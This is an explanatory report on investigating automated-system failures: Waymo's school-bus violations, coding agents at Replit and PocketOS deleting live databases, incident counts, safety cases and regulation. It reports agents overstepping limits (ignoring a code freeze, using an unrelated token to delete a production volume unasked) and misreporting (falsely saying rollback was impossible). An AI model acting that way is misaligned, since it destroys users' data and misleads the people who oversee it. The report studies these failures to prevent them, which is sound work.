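On 5 November Waymo told the Austin school district in a letter that software updates were in place. The district's reply, *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066 and Austin City Code* (Austin ISD, 2025), reported five violations after that letter. In one, a car drove past a bus while a student who had just crossed in front of it was still in the road. Waymo did not finish installing the correction until 17 November, so some of these cars may not yet have had it.

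That explanation cannot apply to later cases. An Austin official quoted in Fox Business' *US investigating Waymo after footage captures self-driving cars illegally moving past school buses in Texas* said that on 1 December a car passed a bus that had been stopped with its red lights flashing for nearly a minute. In early December the district lent Waymo seven buses and a car park for a four-hour test with two Waymo cars. School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses* reports that two or three more violations followed and the district's total had reached 24 by mid-January 2026.

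One of the January incidents had a different cause from the one in the recall. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account, describes how a Waymo car in Austin stopped for a bus on 12 January. The car then sent a remote assistant in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past while the bus's stop arms were still out. Five other vehicles also passed the bus.

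Even with the school-bus formula from earlier in this report, the software would have let the car move, because the formula depends on the fact *signals* and the assistant had supplied the wrong value for it. Changing the priority of Waymo's two rules could not have prevented this violation. Better remedies would be to improve the assistants' view or training, or to keep the car stopped whenever its sensors and the assistant disagree.

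On 6 November 2026 NHTSA opened a recall query, RQ26006, into 2,895 Waymo vehicles to investigate whether an earlier recall had solved the problem. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that NHTSA will assess the remedy and look for the causes of the later incidents. According to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026), which quotes the filing, "a majority" of the incidents NHTSA identified in its first investigation happened after 17 November 2025. The query is not a finding that the repair failed.

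Waymo replied that it had made "significant improvements" around school buses and had received no citations since March. This is compatible with NHTSA's statement, because most of the later incidents could have happened between November and March. At 1.5 violations a week, Austin would have had about 30 in the roughly 20 school weeks between the end of March and early November, so having none would be strong evidence that the cars had improved.

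But an absence of citations is weaker evidence. In its recall report, Waymo counted 12 citations up to mid-November 2025, while the schools in Austin and Atlanta had recorded 25 violations by 20 November. Waymo counted only citations that it linked to the August release, which may explain part of the gap. Citations also depend on somebody reviewing the footage and deciding to issue one. Even if the cars have stopped passing buses, a later change may be the reason, rather than the November repair.

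A better test would compare the number of violations per encounter with a stopped school bus across Waymo's software versions. If the August release caused most of the problem, this rate should have risen when Waymo installed the release and fallen after the repair. A rate that stayed high would suggest other causes. Investigators would also need to classify the later incidents by cause, since a remote assistant's mistake and a recurrence of the original fault require different repairs.

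### A good average and one broken rule

Waymo defended its cars by citing their overall safety. In Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing*, Waymo's chief safety officer says the cars have 12 times fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians than human drivers. Waymo also said it believed its fix had made the cars better than human drivers around school buses.

The low crash rate is real, but it is almost no evidence of whether driverless cars obey the law on stopping for school buses. The law requires drivers to stop because a child may step into the road unexpectedly. A car that illegally passes a bus without hitting anybody adds no crash to the record, and may even lower the crash rate by adding another mile without one. Repeated violations can therefore create a serious risk long before one of them causes an injury.

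The comparison with human drivers around school buses is harder to judge because the number of times each encounters a stopped bus is not known. School Transportation News reports that Austin's bus cameras now record a little over 7,000 illegal passes a year, so Waymo's cars account for less than 1% of them. That would be worse than human performance if Waymo's cars made up a much smaller share of the vehicles that meet stopped buses, but better if they made up 2%.

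Driverless fleets also correct their mistakes differently from individual drivers. Travis Pickford, the Austin district's assistant police chief, told The Texas Tribune (2026) that human drivers tend not to reoffend after a ticket, but that "the Waymos were not learning". A ticket can change one driver's behaviour immediately, whereas Waymo's cars change only when engineers find the fault and install new software. Any car in the fleet can repeat the mistake until then, but a successful repair has the advantage of reaching every car.

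The district asked Waymo to stop operating from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3 to 7 p.m. until it could guarantee compliance. Waymo refused. Koopman argues in *The Waymo School Bus Problem* that the company cared more about expansion than about children's safety, since it kept operating after at least two attempted fixes had failed. The concern that some passengers might switch to human drivers, who crash more often, is a strong argument against withdrawing the cars altogether, but a weaker one against a temporary pause at certain hours.

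Waymo accepted a similar restriction after problems around construction zones, when it limited freeway driving until it could find and correct the causes (Waymo, 2026). It began installing new software on 16 June 2026 and returned to freeways from 25 June. A restriction protects people while engineers test their explanation of a failure, so safety doesn't depend on the first repair being right.

### Vehicle records and reporting duties

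Investigators could explain the Tempe crash because Uber's software had recorded its classifications, predicted paths and planned actions, along with video from inside and outside the car. Volvo's factory-fitted recorders stored information about the car's motion and its seat belts and airbags. Those recorders alone would have shown that the car failed to brake, but not that the software kept reclassifying the woman the car hit.

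Getting the data can take time. Cruise had to bring its car back to a company building before it could transfer the full video, and the police let the car leave after Cruise gave them the 14-second version. Some useful evidence was available sooner. An engineer worked out that the car had moved by using data the remote-assistance centre already had. Companies that operate driverless cars could prepare by automatically sending a short record of every collision and alerting staff as soon as it arrives.

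In the school-bus investigation, NHTSA demanded much more than video. NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025) required Waymo to supply the following for each incident:

- video from at least 30 seconds before a possible violation until at least 30 seconds after it, including any remote assistance
- a synchronised display of the car's planned path and the paths it predicted for other road users
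- a brief explanation of the decision, with further displays if the first ones did not make the behaviour clear

NHTSA also asked how often each car had met a stopped school bus, which investigators need to know to calculate a violation rate. Waymo could face fines of up to $27,874 a day for failing to respond fully. An explanation that comes with the planned and predicted paths is easier to check than a company's statement alone. If Waymo attributed a violation to software wrongly identifying the car as blocking the bus, investigators could check whether the bus's predicted path ran through the car's position.

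The Standing General Order, NHTSA's main reporting rule for automated vehicles, covers crashes. NHTSA's *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026) describes an investigation prompted by a report under this order, after a Waymo car hit a child in January 2026. The school-bus incidents involved no collisions, and the information request has separate instructions for incidents that companies did not have to report under the order. Waymo's monitoring had recorded a violation on 22 September, but NHTSA opened its school-bus investigation because of the footage from Atlanta.

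The Austin violations were discovered only because the district had put cameras on its buses, a programme it started before it knew of any problem with Waymo's cars. On a street without such a camera, the operating company may hold the only record of a violation. Requiring companies to report breaches of selected traffic rules, along with how often each rule applied to their cars, would let regulators notice a pattern before anyone is hurt.

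Someone also needs to examine the reports. After the Tempe crash, the NTSB recommended that NHTSA require developers to submit safety self-assessments before testing on public roads, and that NHTSA evaluate whether their safeguards were adequate. Public access to the data matters too. Bot Mutiny notes that NHTSA's filing on the recall query keeps the total number of school-bus incidents confidential, so outsiders cannot calculate how the violation rate changed after the repair.

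## Investigating failures of software agents

When an LLM agent destroys a company's data, there is normally no accident board to collect the records. The public account usually consists of the user's posts, the supplier's reply and, often, an apology generated by the agent. In the two best-known cases, coding agents deleted live databases during ordinary work, with no attacker involved.

### Replit, July 2025

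Replit sells a service that builds and runs software from instructions in ordinary language. Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a community for people who run software businesses, spent nine days building an app with Replit's agent. According to The Stack, the agent used Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.

According to heise's *Artificial intelligence*, instructions in a project file barred the agent from making changes without explicit permission and required it to show every proposed change first. Lemkin had also declared a code freeze. According to SaaStr, he repeated this eleven times in capital letters. The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database, faked data* (2025) instead places the remark about capitals next to a different complaint, that the agent had invented 4,000 fictional people.

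Nothing enforced these instructions. At the time, Replit used a single database for previews, testing and live use, and the agent could write to it. The agent ran `npm run db:push`, a type of command that changes a database to match the structure recorded in the code. Prisma, which makes database tools, says such commands are intended for development. SaaStr says 1,206 executives' records and more than 1,196 company profiles were deleted.

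The agent then told Lemkin that it had destroyed every version of the database and that a rollback was impossible. He tried one anyway, and it worked. SaaStr calls the statement a lie, but also reports that the agent could not access Replit's documentation on backups, which is a simpler explanation. The Stack points out that Replit's quick-start guide described the rollback feature.

It is unclear how much Lemkin ultimately lost. heise describes a demonstration app that contained real data and puts the loss at about 100 hours of work, but SaaStr gives 100 hours as the time Lemkin had spent before the deletion. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable, and NDTV quotes his promise of a refund and a postmortem. Replit also began to separate development databases from live ones.

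### PocketOS, April 2026

Four companies were involved in the second case. PocketOS makes booking software for car-rental firms. Its founder, Jer Crane, used Anysphere's coding agent, Cursor, which was running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. Railway hosted the database. Information Age reports these roles correctly, but another trade report, *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database* (Mallett, 2026), wrongly describes Anthropic as Cursor's operator. The roles matter because each company controlled a different safeguard. For example, Anysphere could restrict the commands that Cursor ran, but only Railway could decide how to handle a deletion request.

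Live Science's *I violated every principle I was given* dates the deletion to 24 April. Crane gives the fullest account in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. The agent was doing a routine task in the staging environment, a separate copy of the system for testing, when it found a credential that didn't match. It set out to fix this by deleting a volume (a unit of storage), although nobody had asked it to delete anything. This required an API token, a password that lets one program send commands to another, and the agent found one in an unrelated file. Crane had created the token to manage web domains, but it also permitted deletions. A single command deleted the live database in nine seconds, and Railway's system did not ask for confirmation.

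More than 30 hours later, Crane wrote that the backups were also lost, because Railway kept them in the same volume. PocketOS had restored a three-month-old copy, and Crane was helping customers reconstruct their bookings from payment records, calendars and emails.

Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* gives Railway's side. The deletion had only made the customer's backups look unavailable, and Railway also keeps offsite backups. The company recovered all the data, and Information Age reports that Crane later confirmed that the more recent records had been recovered. The OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), an AI-generated entry in a public incident monitor, nevertheless lists "significant data loss".

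The two men also disagree about the token. Crane says every Railway token gives full control. Abdelwahab replies that customers could already limit a token to one project or environment, but concedes that Railway's process didn't make the choice obvious. Both have a point, but none of the options Abdelwahab lists, apart from a system for third-party apps, would limit a token to one kind of action, such as managing domains.

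### Two weaker reports

In September 2026 a developer alleged that Claude Code had deleted 48,218 files from a live project in 103 seconds. The source is a Reddit post that its author has since removed, according to TechRadar's *Do not let programs run commands on your machine*.

A month later, the producers of the Swedish television series *The Challenge Sverige* lost the edited season weeks before its premiere and postponed it to 2027. They blame a "technical breakdown". TechRadar's *Rogue AI agent reportedly deletes full season of Swedish TV show* attributes the claim that they had let an AI agent into the server to unnamed sources in the newspaper Aftonbladet. Yet the same article treats the 48,000 files, reported in an unverified post within the previous three weeks, as a precedent, something "we've seen before".

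### Apologies as evidence

Replit's agent wrote that it had "panicked" and made a catastrophic error of judgement. Tom's Hardware reports that the agent rated the damage 95 out of 100 when Lemkin asked. Cursor's agent listed the rules it had broken, which Crane presents as a confession "on the record". Futurism rightly warns that Crane's account relies heavily on the agent's own diagnosis.

A language model writes its account of a failure afterwards, for a user who has usually already said what went wrong, so it is likely to agree and express regret whatever the cause was. *From Apology to Action* (2026) cites research in which models often produced superficial apologies to satisfy the user. In *Do not yell at the language model*, Goedecke infers from Lemkin's posts that Lemkin pressed the agent until it admitted faults, and notes that Lemkin had it write an apology to Replit's support staff.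 Goedecke argues that forced admissions also make further mistakes more likely, but does not test this.

*You're Right, Let Me Fix It* (Mao, Qian and colleagues, 2026) shows that agents accept blame for problems they didn't cause. The experiment gave agents 365 tasks in which correct work was already in place, then falsely blamed that work for a later problem. The agents could see why the work had been done that way, but didn't have access to the facts that would refute the accusation. The right response was to leave the work alone and ask for evidence. MiniMax-M2.7 performed worst of the 14 models tested, damaging correct work in 60% of runs. Weaker models tended to accept the blame and act on it, while stronger ones often damaged the work even after finding evidence in its favour.

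Lemkin's and Crane's agents did run the commands, so the experiment doesn't exonerate them. But it means that an agent's confession alone is poor evidence, and that anyone who wants to question an agent angrily should first remove its access to live data.

The statements in the two confessions can still be useful if investigators check them one at a time.

| Agent's statement | How to check it | Result so far |
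|---|---|---|
| Replit: a rollback is impossible | Try one | False |
| Replit: it acted because it panicked at an apparently empty database | Compare record counts before and after the command, then rerun with a normal query result | Unknown |
| Cursor: nobody asked it to delete anything | Read the instructions | Crane and Railway agree |
| Cursor: it didn't read Railway's documentation | Read the log of pages it opened | No published log |
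| Cursor: it guessed that the deletion would affect only staging | Read what it wrote before the command, then rerun | Unknown |

The second row helps identify what deleted the records. If Lemkin's database was already empty when the agent queried it, an earlier action had deleted them, and the agent was wrong to attribute the deletion to `db:push`. If the query had merely failed, `db:push` may have deleted them.

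Cursor's agent also quoted a rule against destructive "git commands", such as those that overwrite the shared history of a project's code. Deleting a volume through Railway's API plainly went against the spirit of the rule, but a monitor that enforced the rule as written would have allowed it because it isn't a git command.

### What would establish the cause

An investigator would start with the trace and a list of what each credential permitted at the time, and then recover the text that was in the model's context when it acted. Software for long tasks often shortens or summarises earlier material, so a rule written in a project file may not have been in that context.

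Reruns can then test possible causes, as they did for the Claude security-test incidents. For PocketOS, engineers could copy the staging environment, replace the volume with a disposable one, and restart the agent many times from the point where it encountered the mismatched credential. In half the runs, they could add a note that the volume also serves live customers. If the agent stopped deleting the volume in those runs, its mistaken guess about staging would be a credible cause. If it deleted the volume just as often, the guess would explain little, and engineers could look at other factors, such as pressure to finish the task.

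Outsiders cannot properly investigate these failures with what the users have published. The Stack notes that Lemkin did not post his exact prompts or the full sequence of events, and Crane's post includes the command and the confession but not the steps that led to them. *Replication of Agentic Security Events* (2026), which draws on the Replit case among others, is part of a project that turns real incidents into a benchmark. Such reconstructions can show how often models make similar mistakes, but not why a particular agent acted as it did.

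### Which protection would have prevented the loss

| Protection | Replit | PocketOS |
|---|---|---|
| Narrower permissions | Yes, if the agent could not write to the live database | Yes, if the token covered only domains |
| Confirmation step | Only if Lemkin understood the command | Only if the agent could not confirm it by itself |
| Monitor | Only if it recognised what `db:push` does | Only if its rules covered Railway's API |
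| Separate backups | Limited the loss | Limited the loss, after about two days |

Narrower permissions are the strongest protection in both cases because they don't depend on anybody interpreting a command correctly, but they don't remove every risk. According to Replit's current documentation, the agent cannot modify the live database. But when the user publishes the app, Replit applies any structural changes made with the agent in development, including deleted tables and columns. A user who publishes without checking those changes could still lose data.

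A confirmation step is less dependable because users approve nearly all confirmation requests, and a command such as `npm run db:push` does not show that records may be lost. Crane wants confirmations that an agent cannot complete, such as a text message to the owner. Railway chose to delay deletions instead. Its dashboard already let customers undo a deletion for 48 hours, and the company has now extended this delay to its API, which used to delete volumes immediately. The delay seems the better remedy, since it works even if the user approves the deletion by mistake.

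A monitor for Cursor could have blocked any credential that the user had not assigned to the current task. This rule is simpler than looking for deletions and would have stopped the agent earlier, when it tried to use the token, whatever it planned to do next. The user would need to keep the list of permitted credentials up to date.

Usable backups existed in both cases, but Lemkin believed otherwise because the agent told him so, and Crane because Railway's interface misled him. Companies should therefore practise restoring their data before they need to, without relying on the agent for instructions. According to Aftonbladet, the Swedish producers had no way to recover their edited files.

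### Counting incidents

*The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN et al., 2026) provides the most careful count of incidents. It contains 487 records of events made public between 2022 and early September 2026, drawn from 17 kinds of source, with duplicate reports merged. Of these, 92 were safety failures with no attacker, and 87 of those caused real harm. The 92 are not all failures of LLM agents, because the registry also includes physical machines and cases where a person acted on an AI system's output.

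Of these failures, 95% caused harm, but harmless ones seldom become news, so the figure doesn't show that agents' mistakes are usually harmful. Among vulnerabilities that researchers reported to suppliers, only 2 of 199 had caused harm. The overall figure therefore depends largely on the mix of sources. Of the 336 records where a generative AI system itself acted, 24% involved harm. That share rose to 31% when Kumar and colleagues excluded the records from a single website, and to 40% when they excluded the ten largest sources.

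The same problem affects comparisons between types of agent. Harm occurred in 54% of the records for fully autonomous systems and 8% of those for systems that ask for approval. Only two records in the approval group are either safety failures or attacks seen in real use, and almost all the rest come from security research, so the difference does not show that approval prevents harm.

*What Breaks When LLMs Code?* (2026) started with 16,586 issues that users had posted on GitHub about code models and agent software, and confirmed 547 as safety problems. In *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, deletions made up 39% of the harmful operations, and overwriting or other changes made up 44%. Where the reports showed whether users could recover their files, the loss was at least partly permanent in 40% of cases.

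All these collections miss most incidents. According to *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026), an incident is recorded only if somebody notices the harm, recognises that AI caused it and reports it, and a database then picks up the report. If only half the remaining incidents passed each of these four stages, about 6% would be recorded. The losses at Replit and PocketOS were dramatic, and both users were founders who posted about them in English on X. An employee whose agent overwrites a spreadsheet may not notice. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026) adds that databases built on media coverage over-represent large, English-speaking companies.

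Trends in reported incidents are also hard to interpret. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) notes that public interest in AI increases reporting, while familiarity makes each incident less newsworthy. It suggests that under-reporting is now probably the much larger effect.

### Why the counts give no failure rate

A failure rate is the number of failures divided by the number of tasks that agents attempted, and these collections provide neither total. If the 92 safety failures in the registry were a tenth of the true number, there would have been 920. That would be about one failure per 1,100 tasks if agents had attempted a million tasks, or one per 1.1 million if they had attempted a billion. A company might reasonably refuse the first risk and accept the second. Waymo can calculate crash rates only because it knows how far its cars have driven.

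Benchmarks provide failure rates because researchers count every run. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026) found that coding agents changed unrelated files in up to 21.5% of runs on file-management tasks. But those rates apply to the benchmark's tasks, and many of the violations it counts, such as leaving behind an unrequested test file, are much milder than losing a database. Studies of ordinary use would be more informative. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) cites one by Tang and colleagues that covers 20,574 real coding sessions, which at least gives a known total for calculating failure rates.

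Suppliers can best calculate a failure rate. Railway, for instance, could now calculate the share of API deletions that its customers reverse within 48 hours. It would first have to identify which requests come from agents, because its API handled the PocketOS deletion like a request from an ordinary script.

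## Deciding whether the evidence justifies use

There is no published failure rate for an agent like the online shop's, so the shop has to judge from evidence about its own system. That evidence varies in strength, from a proof about the refund rules to results from a few hundred test claims. A safety case combines this evidence in a structured argument that the system is safe enough for a stated use.

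### The parts of a safety case

A safety case starts with one top claim. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026) recommends that this claim specify the system and model versions, the tasks and operating conditions, the tools, the division of authority and the criteria for acceptable risk. A claim such as "The refund agent is safe" specifies none of these, so readers would find it hard to know what evidence would support or refute it.

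Supporting claims divide the top claim into parts that people can check, and each rests on evidence and assumptions. A defeater is a reason to doubt a claim. *Automating Quality Assessment with NLP of LLM-Generated Defeaters* (2026) describes eliminative argumentation, which builds confidence by removing doubts one at a time. Any remaining doubts should stay in the document so that whoever approves the system can weigh them.

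*Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) works through a scenario in which a company called RobotCorp uses a coding agent built on Google's Gemini 2.5. The top claim is that the agent, including any updates, has less than a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing unacceptable harm over the next three months. By the rule of three, showing this from a record without such harm alone would take about 30,000 independent three-month deployments, so most of the support must come from controls on what the agent can do. The paper argues that a case would be possible once engineers have built those controls and gathered the evidence, not that the agent is ready now. The argument is meant to help managers decide whether to fund that work.

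### A case for the refund agent

Suppose the shop receives 10,000 claims a month. A language model decides each claim and writes the reason, and a monitor checks every refund command before any money moves. The shop's top claim might be:

*From January to March, version 3 of the agent, deciding English-language claims of up to £200, will never pay more than £200 on a claim, and will leave at most 50 customers a month without a refund they are owed.*

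The evidence cannot show whether 50 is acceptable, so the shop must justify that number separately. The table lists six supporting claims, with made-up evidence.

| Supporting claim | Status | Evidence | Finding that would defeat it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The written rules block late refunds and refunds above £200, and no others | Proved | A solver covered every amount and date | The rules count the return period from the order, but the policy counts it from delivery |
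| No refund that breaks the rules goes through | Enforced | Only the monitor holds the payment credential | A payment with no matching entry in the monitor's log |
| The agent decides at most 1% of claims wrongly | Estimated | No mistakes in 300 test claims | Auditors find ten mistakes in 300 recent claims |
| Every decision leaves a complete record | Enforced | The software cannot pay or close a claim until it has saved the required fields | A record doesn't show which photograph the agent saw |
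| The stated reason produced the decision | Estimated | Reruns with the stated fact changed | The agent still rejects most claims after the change |
| A customer who appeals gets a wrong rejection corrected | Assumed | None, apart from an address for appeals | In a trial, staff uphold most wrong rejections |

### Finding the weakest link

A reviewer can test the top claim by supposing that each supporting claim is false. A 1% error rate allows 100 mistakes a month. In the worst case, all of them are wrong rejections, and the top claim holds only if appeals correct at least half. If 60% of the wrongly rejected customers appealed and staff reversed 70% of those rejections, appeals would correct 42 and leave 58 customers without their refunds. The shop has measured neither percentage, so its top claim depends on the one supporting claim that has no evidence.

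The shop could test its appeals process by mixing known wrong rejections into the staff's ordinary work, but it might be easier to test the agent on another 300 claims. If the agent made no mistakes on those either, the upper limit on its error rate would fall to 0.5%, or 50 mistakes a month, and the top claim would no longer depend on appeals.

Several claims may also rest on the same assumption. Suppose the person who wrote the rules counted the return period from the order date, and the staff who marked the test refund claims did the same. The results from the solver, the monitor and the test would all agree, but customers with late deliveries would lose refunds they were owed. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* warns against pooling evidence without considering such common causes. Having an outsider mark a few refund claims using only the policy might expose the error, whereas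 having the same staff mark another 300 would not.

The argument can fail even if every supporting claim is true. If the agent pays £150 twice on the same refund claim, each payment command is within the £200 limit, but the customer receives £300. So the reviewer must check that the supporting claims together establish the top one. Here the shop needs a limit on the total paid for each refund claim.

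A safety case also goes out of date. Huang proposes a ledger in which evidence from one deployment cannot be transferred to another. If the shop switches to a new language model in February, the proof about the rules still holds, but the error rate and the reruns describe the old agent. Dykstra (2026) argues in *Accountable partial understanding* that organisations should assign responsibility for what they do not fully understand and keep their assumptions current. Dykstra also suggests measuring "invalidation latency", which for the shop would be roughly the time from the model change until somebody withdraws the 1% estimate.

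### Confirmation bias and independent challenge

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, has argued that safety cases invite confirmation bias. People who must show that a system is safe tend to look for evidence that it is, whereas people doing a hazard analysis look for ways it could cause harm.

The standard example is the Nimrod, a British military patrol aircraft. In 2006 one caught fire over Afghanistan and all 14 people aboard died, although the aircraft had a recent safety case. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review (2009) concluded that the safety case was undermined by a widespread assumption that the Nimrod was safe anyway because it had flown successfully for decades.

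The usual response is to have an independent reviewer, with no stake in approval, look for defeaters. Independence is not enough, because the Nimrod's safety case had an independent adviser, and Haddon-Cave found that the adviser had failed to read the reports it was supposed to check. A company could test its reviewers by planting faults in a copy of the case, such as the wrong start date for the return period, and counting how many the reviewers find. Reviewers also need the authority to delay a launch.

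Leveson's criticism is a good reason to write down what would defeat each claim before gathering the evidence, but a weaker reason to abandon safety cases. Without a safety case, the shop would probably still rely on its appeals process, but a reviewer would find it harder to notice that nobody had tested that process.

### What outsiders can check

Customers, researchers and regulators can challenge a safety case only if they can see the evidence. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng et al., 2026) records what developers had published about 30 prominent agents by 31 December 2025. It covers 12 chat applications, 5 browser agents and 13 business platforms, chosen from 95 candidates. To qualify, an agent had to work with little supervision, handle general tasks, and meet a threshold for public interest or for its developer's importance. Cursor and Replit's agent, both of which deleted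 databases in the incidents described earlier, were candidates but were not selected.

Seven researchers filled in 45 fields for each agent from documentation, websites, demonstrations and papers, and at least one other researcher reviewed each entry. The researchers did not test the agents' behaviour. Developers had four weeks to correct the drafts, but only 23% responded, and four of the 30 gave substantive comments.

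Eight of the 45 fields for each agent concern safety and evaluation. Across the 30 agents, that makes 240 entries, and Staufer and colleagues found no public information for 135 of them. Developers of 25 agents disclosed no internal safety results, and the researchers found third-party testing for only three.

The index lists safety evaluations of the agent itself, rather than just its language model, for four agents: ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use. The distinction matters because agents often comply with harmful requests more readily than the same models do as chatbots, according to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*. Even four may be too high, since the evidence cited for Claude Code is a section on agentic misuse in the report on a model, Claude Opus 4.5. Elsewhere, the index counts only two agents with a dedicated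 report.

The total of 135 also needs some care, because one of the eight fields is for known incidents, and an empty entry there may mean that the agent has had none. The researchers found incidents or reported security concerns for eight agents, so at most 22 of the gaps are in that field. Without it, at least 113 of 210 fields would still be empty, or 54%, compared with 56% when it is included.

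A larger limitation is that the index relies on public documents. An empty field means that the researchers found nothing published, but the developer may have tested carefully in private. A completed field does not show that an agent is safe, either. HubSpot, for example, reports that a security firm tested its business agents, but does not publish the method or results. The index is therefore weak evidence of how safe the agents are, although it is good evidence of how little outsiders can check.

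A business that deploys somebody else's agent has a similar problem. Staufer and colleagues point out that the business cannot inspect the underlying model, while the platform's developer cannot foresee every use. The refund shop could test its own claims and control its own payment credential, but it would have to trust the supplier about how the model was trained.

The 2025 edition of the AI Agent Index appears to be the latest, since the index's website still showed it in June 2026. Its figures therefore predate many current agents. The previous edition, *The AI Agent Index* (Casper, Bailey and colleagues, 2025), covered 67 systems and found published external safety evaluations for 9% of them. The two editions used different selection criteria, so a comparison provides little evidence of whether disclosure has improved.

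### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act will require more evidence, but only for systems it classifies as high-risk. Annex III of the Act lists uses such as recruitment, education, law enforcement and access to essential services. Annex I covers AI in products that already have their own safety laws, such as medical devices. Neither annex covers an ordinary shop's refund agent.

The EU has postponed the AI Act's main duties, which were due to start in August 2026 for Annex III. Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) explains that technical standards and official guidance were late. An amending law, reproduced in Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), took effect on 27 July 2026 and moved the start to 2 December 2027 for Annex III and 2 August 2028 for Annex I. From those dates, providers' technical documentation must demonstrate that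 their systems comply, so the Act requires evidence, though not specifically a safety case.

The postponement covers the duties on human oversight and records. The European Commission's *Article 14* requires designs that let people understand a system's limits, interpret and override its output, and stop it safely. The people in charge must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. The article does not set a minimum share of errors they must catch. A company could therefore provide a stop button and a warning about bias without knowing whether its staff notice wrong decisions, so a safety case should include a trial that tests whether they do.

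The European Commission's *Article 12* requires systems to be able to log events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people identify risks and monitor the system in use. For most systems, the article doesn't list exactly what the logs must contain, and it doesn't require a reason for each decision.

The European Commission's *Article 86* lets people demand an explanation if they consider themselves harmed by a decision that has legal or similarly significant effects and was made using the output of an Annex III system. The organisation that made the decision must explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. This right does not apply to systems that manage critical infrastructure.

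The amending law did not postpone Article 86, which has formally applied since 2 August 2026. But the rules that classify systems as high-risk do not apply until December 2027. The amended Act also seems to exempt high-risk systems already in use by then unless their design later changes significantly, though systems intended for public authorities have a separate deadline of August 2030. It is therefore unclear whether anyone can use the Article 86 right yet.

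The right to an explanation under the GDPR, the EU's older data protection law, may matter more than the one in Article 86. AlgoSoc argues that Article 86 is relevant only where the GDPR does not already give this right. The GDPR covers significant decisions made solely by automated means in any sector, so a rejected refund might qualify if it affects the customer significantly enough. In February 2025 the EU's Court of Justice considered the case of a customer who was refused a phone contract worth €10 a month after an automated credit check. It ruled that the explanation must describe the procedure and principles actually applied, so a plausible reason that played no part in the decision would not be enough.

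### Driverless vehicles and voluntary standards

The AI Act's articles on oversight, records and explanation do not apply directly to driverless cars, which remain under vehicle law. The 2026 amendments treat machinery, including many robots, in the same way.

Great Britain has a separate regime for driverless vehicles, the Automated Vehicles Act 2024. The government must be satisfied that a vehicle can drive itself safely and legally before authorising it. The Act defines "legally" as an acceptably low risk of committing a traffic offence, so a low crash rate would not be enough to authorise a car that repeatedly drives through red lights. In setting safety principles, the government must aim for vehicles to be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, a stricter standard than the average driver in Waymo's benchmark. The Act also makes it a crime for companies to withhold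 or falsify certain safety information and provides for inspectors to investigate incidents. In 2025 the government said it planned to implement the Act fully in the second half of 2027.

UL 4600, a voluntary standard for autonomous products such as driverless cars, is the most direct demand for a safety case. The safety organisation UL first published it in 2020 and issued a third edition in 2023. It requires a company to state its safety claims, argue for them, support them with evidence and submit the result to independent assessment. Its long lists of hazards and common mistakes partly counter confirmation bias, because the company must address dangers it might not have thought of. The standard doesn't set a maximum crash rate, so a company can still choose a weak top claim, which a reviewer should examine first.

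IEEE 7001, a voluntary standard that the engineering association IEEE approved in 2021, concerns the reasons for a system's behaviour. It defines levels of transparency from 0 to 5 for different groups, including users, the public, certifiers and accident investigators. At the middle levels for users, a system can answer "why did you just do that?" and, one level higher, "what would you do if…?", much like the Explainer in the nuclear-waste rover.

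| Rule | Status in December 2026 | Demands evidence of safety | Demands reasons for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Articles 12 and 14 | From December 2027 or August 2028 | Partly, through logs and oversight | No |
| AI Act, Article 86 | Formally in force, practical effect unclear | No | Yes |
| GDPR | In force | No | Yes, for significant automated decisions |
| Automated Vehicles Act 2024 | Full implementation planned for 2027 | Yes | Mainly when investigating incidents |
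| UL 4600 | Voluntary | Yes | No |
| IEEE 7001 | Voluntary | No | Yes, at higher levels |

A company that follows UL 4600 could have an excellent safety case and still be unable to tell a passenger why its car stopped. A robot that makes dangerous decisions could reach a high transparency level under IEEE 7001 by explaining them accurately.
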